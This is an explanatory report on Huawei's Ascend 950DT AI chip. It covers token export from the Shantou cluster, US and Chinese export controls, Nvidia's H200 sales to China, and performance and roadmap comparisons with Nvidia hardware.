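The Shantou cluster opened in mid-November in Guangdong province, on China's southern coast. Huawei built it with several other Chinese companies for 1 billion yuan ($150 million), and a local company, Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry, runs it. No chip count has been published. At the September price, the whole budget would have bought 4,000 cards, so the real number must be well below that unless the partners got a large discount.

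Shanghai has the earliest 950DT cluster with a known location, though some of the other SuperPoDs that Huawei had delivered by mid-September may be older. ServerNews, relaying a report from Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, calls Shantou the first cluster in China to use the 950DT, but the same article dates the Shanghai cluster to September, two months earlier. The article's headline describes Shantou more narrowly as the first cluster for "export", which is probably correct.

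### How token export works

Shantou sells AI output to customers abroad, a business known in China as "token export". A user in another country sends a prompt, and servers in Shantou run the model and send back the answer, so the chips stay in China.

The partners put the cluster at a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. This shortens the route but isn't necessary for bandwidth, because text takes up so little data. The best speed Huawei Cloud has reported for the 910C is 2,400 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, and at four bytes per token, 1,024 chips would send out about 10 megabytes per second, which a fast home internet connection could carry.

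Light takes about 15 milliseconds to travel through 3,000 km of fiber, so a customer that far from the chips would wait an extra 30 milliseconds, there and back, for the first token. The rest of the answer arrives as fast as the chips produce it. An autonomous agent that makes hundreds of short requests one after another would have this delay on each request.

Buying tokens is simpler than renting a cluster, but the operator chooses the model, the number format and the chip. The customer's prompts are also sent to China, which rules out the service for companies that cannot send confidential or personal data there. Customers who rent a cluster from Huawei Cloud can run their own models, but they should ask whether the chips are in China.

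### Reported demand in other countries

There is little evidence that the chip itself has been sold outside China. In July, 李 reported a market rumor that a South Korean cloud company had secured a first batch of 2,000 Ascend 950 chips and that Huawei was pursuing deals in Russia and Malaysia. 李 noted that there was no official confirmation and didn't specify whether the chips were 950DTs or 950PRs. Two thousand chips would fill about two SuperPoDs.

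In November the Chilean technology site TransMedia reported that Huawei would invest in data centers with the 950DT in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia. *Brasil, Chile, México y Colombia los cuatro países para nuevas inversiones* (2026) describes new investments, not data centers already in operation. A small site's headline is not enough to show that Huawei has set aside any chips for the region, especially when the company cannot fill its orders in China.

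### Does US law forbid using the 950DT?

In May 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. BIS soon softened the announcement to a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, but the underlying guidance stayed much the same.

Under its export rules, the US claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American software or machines, and Huawei generally needs a license for them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of these rules in its latest revision. General Prohibition 10 also forbids anyone to buy, sell, use or service a product they know was involved in a violation of the rules. BIS presumed that the 910B, 910C and 910D had involved a violation.

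The guidance's reasoning very probably also covers the 950DT, although the guidance did not name the chip, which Huawei announced four months later. US controls on data center chips apply from a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. Even the slowest 950DT, at 804 TFLOPS in FP8, has a TPP of 6,432. SMIC, which makes the chip's logic dies, also relies on American equipment. To show that the 950DT was lawful, a customer would have to prove that Huawei had a license or had made the chip without controlled American technology, and neither seems likely.

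The prohibition covers using the chip as well as buying it, so it can apply to customers who rent it. For a company that runs its own programs on a 950DT cluster, the safest assumption is that it is using the chip. The case is less clear for someone who buys tokens, since the seller runs the model and the buyer may not know what hardware it runs on. A customer in Shantou would find it harder to claim not to know, because the publicity there mentions the 950DT.

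A customer with American suppliers, investors or bank accounts has more to lose from a BIS penalty than one that does no business in the United States. Companies also face pressure from China, whose commerce ministry warned in May 2025 that anyone who helped enforce the American guidance could be breaking Chinese law.

### The brief return of Nvidia's H200

US policy on Nvidia's chips changed several times in 2026, and each change affected how much Chinese customers needed Huawei's. In January the United States began reviewing applications to export the H200, a Hopper-generation chip with more memory than the H100, to China case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register capped a product's shipments to China at half of what its maker had shipped to US customers. Buyers also had to check their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

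Nvidia's H200 chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the U.S. government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Few arrived at first. By July more Chinese companies had licenses, but deliveries were still negligible because the U.S. and Chinese governments were scrutinizing them, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

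Beijing allowed the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's US license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but China required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, but she gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

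### The limits on renting American chips

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips by renting time in data centers abroad. BIS had required a license since 2023 to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, and repeated this in guidance on May 31, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Malaysian data center could buy the chips itself and rent them to a Chinese customer.

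Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

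Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a total TPP of 12 million, at one data center or across several that work as one. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. Matching their combined rated speed would take about 1,540 of the 950DT version in Huawei's SuperPoD. Small Chinese developers can therefore keep renting Nvidia chips abroad, while a company that trains large models needs thousands and will exceed the limit.

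The rule also makes it harder for some of Huawei's potential customers to get Nvidia chips. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license unless the buyer is a US company or belongs to one. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted from them. Malaysia and Brazil appear in the unconfirmed reports of Huawei's foreign plans. A Brazilian company can apply for a US license to buy Nvidia chips, rent them from someone who has them, or use Huawei's and accept the risk under the 2025 guidance.

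Another part of the rule covers purchases through intermediaries, which is how Huawei got TSMC dies for its older chips. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data center chip, and designers in certain countries have fewer ways to prove otherwise. This makes it harder for Huawei to get dies for the 950DT the same way, though SMIC already makes that chip's compute dies.

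### China's draft export controls

China could also restrict foreign use of the 950DT. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

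Token export from Shantou fits that exemption, since foreign users reach the model over the internet. Renting a cluster in China is probably unaffected too, as long as the customer gets computing time and not the technology behind the cluster. But to build a 950DT data center in Chile or Malaysia, Huawei might have to hand over cluster designs, software and technical help that are on the list, and would then need a license. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The draft would therefore make it easier for foreign customers to rent the chip in China than to have it installed at home.

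### Do the US controls hold Huawei back or create its market?

Supporters of the controls want to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said the remote-access rule would help protect America's lead in AI, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The 950DT's older manufacturing process, scarce HBM and rising price support the case for the controls.

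Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the controls give Huawei a market it would otherwise have to compete for. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding China "is a disservice to our country", and The Next Web quotes him calling a shift to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America. Huang had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but Martin Lau, president of Tencent, which buys chips, also said the remote-access rule would speed up development of domestic alternatives, though it would hurt Chinese AI in the short term, ServerNews reports. 李 cites a TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server chip market in 2026.

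The two sides are mostly talking about different controls. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment, foundries and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how many 950DTs Huawei can make, while restrictions on Nvidia's finished chips lead more customers to want the 950DT. Beijing adds to that demand by keeping most US-licensed Nvidia H200s out of the mainland, so Washington is only partly responsible for Huawei's protected market.

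While Huawei is short of memory, extra demand mainly raises its prices. The H200's brief return is a rough test of this. Nvidia's H200 sales reached $2.4 billion in one quarter, not far below the $3 billion a quarter that Huawei expected to average from all its AI chips in 2026, yet Huawei still had more orders than it could fill. A larger supply of H200s would probably have lowered 950DT prices before leaving any of Huawei's chips unsold.

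The longer-term effect depends more on software, which should improve as more customers adapt their models to Ascend chips. If Nvidia returned to China in a few years, Huawei would be competing with much better software than it had when Nvidia left, even if its chips were still slower.

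## How the 950DT compares with Nvidia's chips and with its successor

The 950DT trails Nvidia's chips by more on some tasks than on others. It does about half as much FP8 arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 but reads its memory about a fifth faster.

The speeds in the table are peak ratings. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high, but those apply only when half of a model's weights are zero, so the table uses the lower ones.

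| | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.98 PFLOPS | no native support | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.98 PFLOPS | no native support | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 2026 |
| 950DT, fastest version | 1.03 PFLOPS | 2.0 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2026 |
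| 950DT in the SuperPoD | 0.92 PFLOPS | 1.8 PFLOPS | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 2026 |

### Half the arithmetic, more bandwidth

Huawei's ratings allow a rough estimate of how many multipliers the chip has. Lockwood notes that they combine the speeds of the matrix and vector cores. The matrix cores double their speed each time the number format halves in length, while the vector cores' contribution seems to stay the same. The three ratings (547 TFLOPS in FP16, 1,034 in FP8 and 2,007 in MXFP4) then fit only if the matrix cores supply about 487 TFLOPS in FP16 and the vector cores about 60. If each of the 36 matrix cores still does 4,096 multiply-and-adds per cycle, as in the Ascend 910 of 2019, the chip runs at 1.65 GHz.

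That comes to about 147,000 FP16 multiply-and-adds per cycle. The H100 does about 270,000 and runs slightly faster, at about 1.8 GHz. Both chips have roughly 800 mm² of compute silicon, so Huawei fits little more than half as many multipliers into the same area. Epoch AI attributes the larger gap between the 950 and the B300 to transistor density, the design of the matrix units, clock speed and power limits, among other things. Huawei also devotes more of the chip to vector work, which probably adds to the difference.

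Memory bandwidth depends much less on how well a company can make logic dies. The H100 reads from five HBM stacks at about 670 GB/s each, while the 950DT reads from four newer stacks at about 1 TB/s each. Nvidia made a similar upgrade in 2024, when it paired the H100's processor with newer memory and sold it as the H200, which has 20 percent more bandwidth than the 950DT.

For a 70-billion-parameter model in FP8, the 950DT could generate at most 57 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 48 on the H100 and 114 on the B300. Reading a 4,000-token prompt would take 0.56 seconds on the 950DT at 1 PFLOPS and 0.28 seconds on the H100. Computing speed limits prompt reading, and it also limits decoding when many users share a batch, so the H100 would overtake the 950DT at about 150 users. The H100 could rarely serve that many users with this model, because the weights leave only 10 GB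 of its memory for all their KV caches.

Training depends mostly on arithmetic and is therefore where the 950DT is weakest. In 16-bit formats its peak is 55 percent of the H100's.

### Rated speed and measured speed

The older 910C is rated at 81 percent of the H100's FP16 speed and 96 percent of its memory bandwidth, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* puts its inference performance at roughly 60 percent of the H100's. If the 950DT falls as far short of its ratings, its actual prefill speed will be closer to 40 percent of the H100's than to 50 percent.

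Han and colleagues timed softmax on the Ascend 950PR, and *CANNBot-CAKE* used the same chip to test code written by AI agents. These published measurements show how well programmers and agents use parts of the chip, but they can't be converted into tokens per second for a whole model on the 950DT.

Even a whole-model benchmark can mislead if the two chips run different software. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another, with each user receiving about 35 tokens per second in both cases. That difference is larger than the B300's rated lead over the 950DT in FP8.

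### Was the big machine 6.7 times as powerful as Nvidia's?

In 2025 Xu said that the planned SuperPoD of 8,192 chips would have 6.7 times the computing power of the NVL144, a system Nvidia was to launch in the second half of 2026. Nvidia has since renamed that system NVL72. The 144 in the old name was the number of compute dies, two in each of the system's 72 Rubin packages.

The table compares Huawei's planned and actual machines with this Nvidia rack.

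| Multiple of Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin rack | Planned, 8,192 chips | Actual, 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (packages) | 114 | 14 |
| FP8 speed | 6.3 | 0.75 |
| HBM capacity | 57 | 4.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 21 | 2.6 |
| Bandwidth of links between chips | 63 | 6.6 |

Xu's figure was about right for the machine he described. The one Huawei now sells is a quarter slower than Nvidia's rack in FP8, although it still has more memory and more than twice the memory bandwidth. (Xu also said that Huawei's machine had 56.8 times as many chips. He had counted Nvidia's dies but Huawei's packages, and an Ascend 950 contains two compute dies as well.)

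The link figures overstate how well Huawei's system compares with Nvidia's. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed to any other chip at the same time. Epoch AI describes the planned SuperPoD as a hierarchy of 64 chips per cabinet, 16 cabinets per pod and eight pods joined by a further layer of switches. Data for a distant chip has to pass through shared connections that may be congested. Huawei's figure is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly. Huawei hasn't published the numbers needed to judge whether it does. The 1,024-chip machine is the size of one pod, so its data doesn't have to pass through the top layer of switches.

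Mixture-of-experts models benefit more than most models from large machines, because spreading the experts over more chips leaves fewer on each. Huawei says that 96 percent of the messages between experts are only two bytes long. If so, the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of its links.

### What the extra chips cost

The 16 compute cabinets in Huawei's machine draw about 1.6 MW, based on Huawei's figure of roughly 100 kW per cabinet. Nvidia's Rubin rack draws roughly 200 kW. Huawei's machine therefore uses about eight times the power but does less FP8 arithmetic, so it uses more than ten times as much energy per operation. It uses only about three times as much energy per byte read from memory.

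Huawei's disadvantage has grown since the previous generation. That generation's 384-chip machine did almost twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's Blackwell rack, though it used about four times the power.

Huawei's system also takes up more floor space, with 16 compute cabinets against Nvidia's single rack. The full design would have filled 1,000 m². Even if an Ascend chip were as reliable as a Rubin, a machine with 14 times as many chips would lose one 14 times as often, and the optical links between cabinets can fail too. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip Blackwell racks.

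Huawei's next machine, which links 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, shows how much of this burden comes from the optics. It uses near-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals to light beside the chip instead of in plug-in modules at the edge of the board. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that 5,500 of the new units replace 48,000 conventional modules, save more than 550 kW and double the time between failures. TechNode gives 40,000 modules, but 48,000 fits better because, at 800 gigabits per second each, 48,000 modules carry almost the same total as 5,500 units at 7.2 terabits per second. Huawei promises 99.8 percent availability, or about 17 hours of downtime a year.

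### Total output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million will have that of 23 million. Huawei would thus produce 3.8 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. It would make about a quarter as many chips, and its average chip would equal 0.6 of an H100, compared with 3.9 H100s for Nvidia's.

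Epoch AI calculates these numbers by dividing a chip's FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS and multiplying by the number of chips. The 910C doesn't support FP8, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 speed by the H100's FP16 speed of 989 TFLOPS. The fastest 950DT counts as 0.52 H100s and a B300 as 2.3 H100s.

The unit doesn't account for memory, links, software or how much of the rated speed customers get. If all Huawei's chips fell as far short of their ratings as the 910C seems to, the 880,000 would drop to about 650,000, or less than 3 percent of Nvidia's output. The unit also leaves out FP4, at which the B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the fastest 950DT, rather than 4.4 times.

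Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates total bandwidth only for chips with Chinese HBM, and puts it at 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026. Extending the same method to all 1.5 million chips gives between 5 and 6 percent. Huawei's share is therefore larger for decode than for training, but small for both.

### The 960DT arrives three quarters early

According to 杨, Wang Tao said in September 2026 that the Ascend 960DT, the successor to the 950DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027 instead of the fourth. The 960PR would follow in the third quarter, one quarter ahead of plan.

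ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which relays a report by The Register, gives the 960DT 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s, with 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 in FP4. The 960DT details are more reliable than Violante (2026) suggests in *Huawei Ascend 960DT e 980*, which treats the new roadmap as a leak of doubtful reliability. Wang announced the date himself, and 288 GB is twice the 950DT's 144 GB, as Xu had promised a year earlier. Huawei also rates its 4,096-chip machine at 8 EFLOPS in FP8, or about 2 PFLOPS per chip.

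The 960PR changed more. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, says its FP4 speed is double what Huawei had led people to expect, and ServerNews puts it at 8 PFLOPS. That is twice as fast as the 960DT, so the two 960 chips, unlike the two 950s, probably don't share a compute die.

An early 960DT won't raise Huawei's total output while HBM supply limits production. Each 960DT uses as much memory as three 96 GB 950DTs but has the computing power of only about two. With a fixed supply of HBM, switching to the new chip would give customers fewer but faster chips, and would cut Huawei's total FP8 computing power by about a quarter and its total memory bandwidth by a fifth.

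### Does Huawei double its computing power every year?

Xu promised a new generation each year with twice the computing power of the last. The table combines Huawei's published figures with the ones ServerNews reports for the later chips.

| | 910C | 950DT | 960DT | 970 | 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2026 | early 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| FP8, PFLOPS | none | 1.03 | 2 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
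| FP4, PFLOPS | none | 2.0 | 4 | 14 | 28 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 384 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.2 | 4 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 38.4 |
| Links, TB/s | 0.8 | 2 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 8 |

Huawei has not kept the promise so far. The 950DT is slower than the 910C in FP16, the fastest floating-point format both chips support, and is faster only in formats that use fewer bits per number.

Huawei would keep that promise early with the 960DT, which doubles the 950DT's speed in both FP8 and FP4 and has 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. The 960DT's interconnect links barely improve, however, although Xu had promised twice as many ports.

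After the 960DT, performance grows at different rates in FP8 and FP4. The 970 is now planned to have 3.6 PFLOPS in FP8, 10 percent less than the 4 PFLOPS Xu announced, but 14 PFLOPS in FP4 instead of 8. If it still arrives in the fourth quarter of 2028, it will come seven quarters after the 960DT, which is a long time for an 80 percent increase in FP8. From late 2026 to 2029, the roadmap shows performance slightly less than doubling each year in FP8 and slightly more than doubling in FP4, though nearly all of that growth is still only planned.

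The roadmap also gives speeds per chip, which Huawei can double by putting more silicon into each one. Epoch AI says that SMIC makes the 950 and the 960 on the same process, and that the 970 will probably move to one only about 20 percent denser. Most of the gain therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. If a 960 needs twice the silicon of a 950, each wafer yields half as many chips and no more total computing power.

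### Why Epoch AI expects the gap to last until 2030

Nvidia is also making its packages larger, and it starts with denser transistors. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best processes to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through the end of the decade. Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack two layers of logic. With TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, this would give it more than 500 million transistors per square millimeter of chip area, compared with 137 million for the process SMIC is expected to have by then.

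More Chinese memory would help Huawei but wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia. Counting only chips made with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 the HBM lead falls to 11 times, but the lead in computing power per gigabyte rises to nine times, so the total lead is still about 100 times. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be less than a fifth of Nvidia's in 2028.

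Before Huawei brought forward the 960DT's launch, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead per chip to reach 17.5 times in 2027, based on FP4 performance of 35 PFLOPS for Rubin and 2 PFLOPS for the 950. The lead would be just under nine times against the 960DT and less than 4.5 times against the 960PR.

Its broader estimate, that Huawei's chips trail by three to four years, still holds for arithmetic speed after the change. The 960DT will match the FP8 speed of the H100 from 2022, and the 970, due in 2028, will slightly pass the FP4 speed of the B300 from 2025. The lag in memory bandwidth is much shorter, because the 960DT would pass the B300 less than two years after the B300's release.

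### Huawei's case: larger systems, better software, stacked logic

Huawei argues that customers should compare whole systems rather than individual chips, because chips fall short of their rated speed when they have to wait for data. In his September speech, Wang said that communication takes up more than 40 percent of training time in clusters of conventional servers. According to 杨, Wang cited a Huawei simulation of 100,000 chips in which 4,096-chip SuperPoDs raised the share of rated speed that the chips used by 2.75 times compared with eight-chip servers.

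The two numbers are hard to reconcile. If communication takes 40 percent of the time, removing all of it makes training only 1.67 times as fast. Communication would have to take at least 64 percent of the time for its removal to make training 2.75 times as fast. The simulation also used eight-chip servers as its baseline, while Nvidia sells racks of 72 chips.

There is more evidence for the software argument. Wang said that outsiders now make up 61 percent of CANN's developers, that developers have trained more than 40 models on Ascend from the start, and that PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming library, supports direct installation for Ascend. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA.

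Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, its name for stacking logic dies, for the years after 2030. The method splits a circuit between two layers joined by dense copper connections. This fits more transistors into each square millimeter of chip area without a finer process, and lets some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of a long one across the die. Huawei first used LogicFolding in its 2026 Kirin phone processor, where it reports 54 percent more transistors per unit area. It also claims 41 percent lower power and a 13 percent higher clock speed, but at different settings, so a phone can't have both.

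The first Ascend with LogicFolding is the 990, due in 2030. By 2031 Huawei wants to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process.

A phone processor is a much easier place to start stacking dies than an AI chip. Heat escapes less easily from a stack, and a phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, compared with hundreds for an AI chip. Larger dies are also more likely to have defects. Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Kirin dies, which measure 137 mm², have none. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would be free of defects, and about 1 percent of two-die stacks. For 400 mm² dies, like those in the Ascend 950, the figures would be 35 percent and 12 percent. Huawei could discard fewer stacks by testing dies before bonding them, or by switching off faulty cores as it does now.
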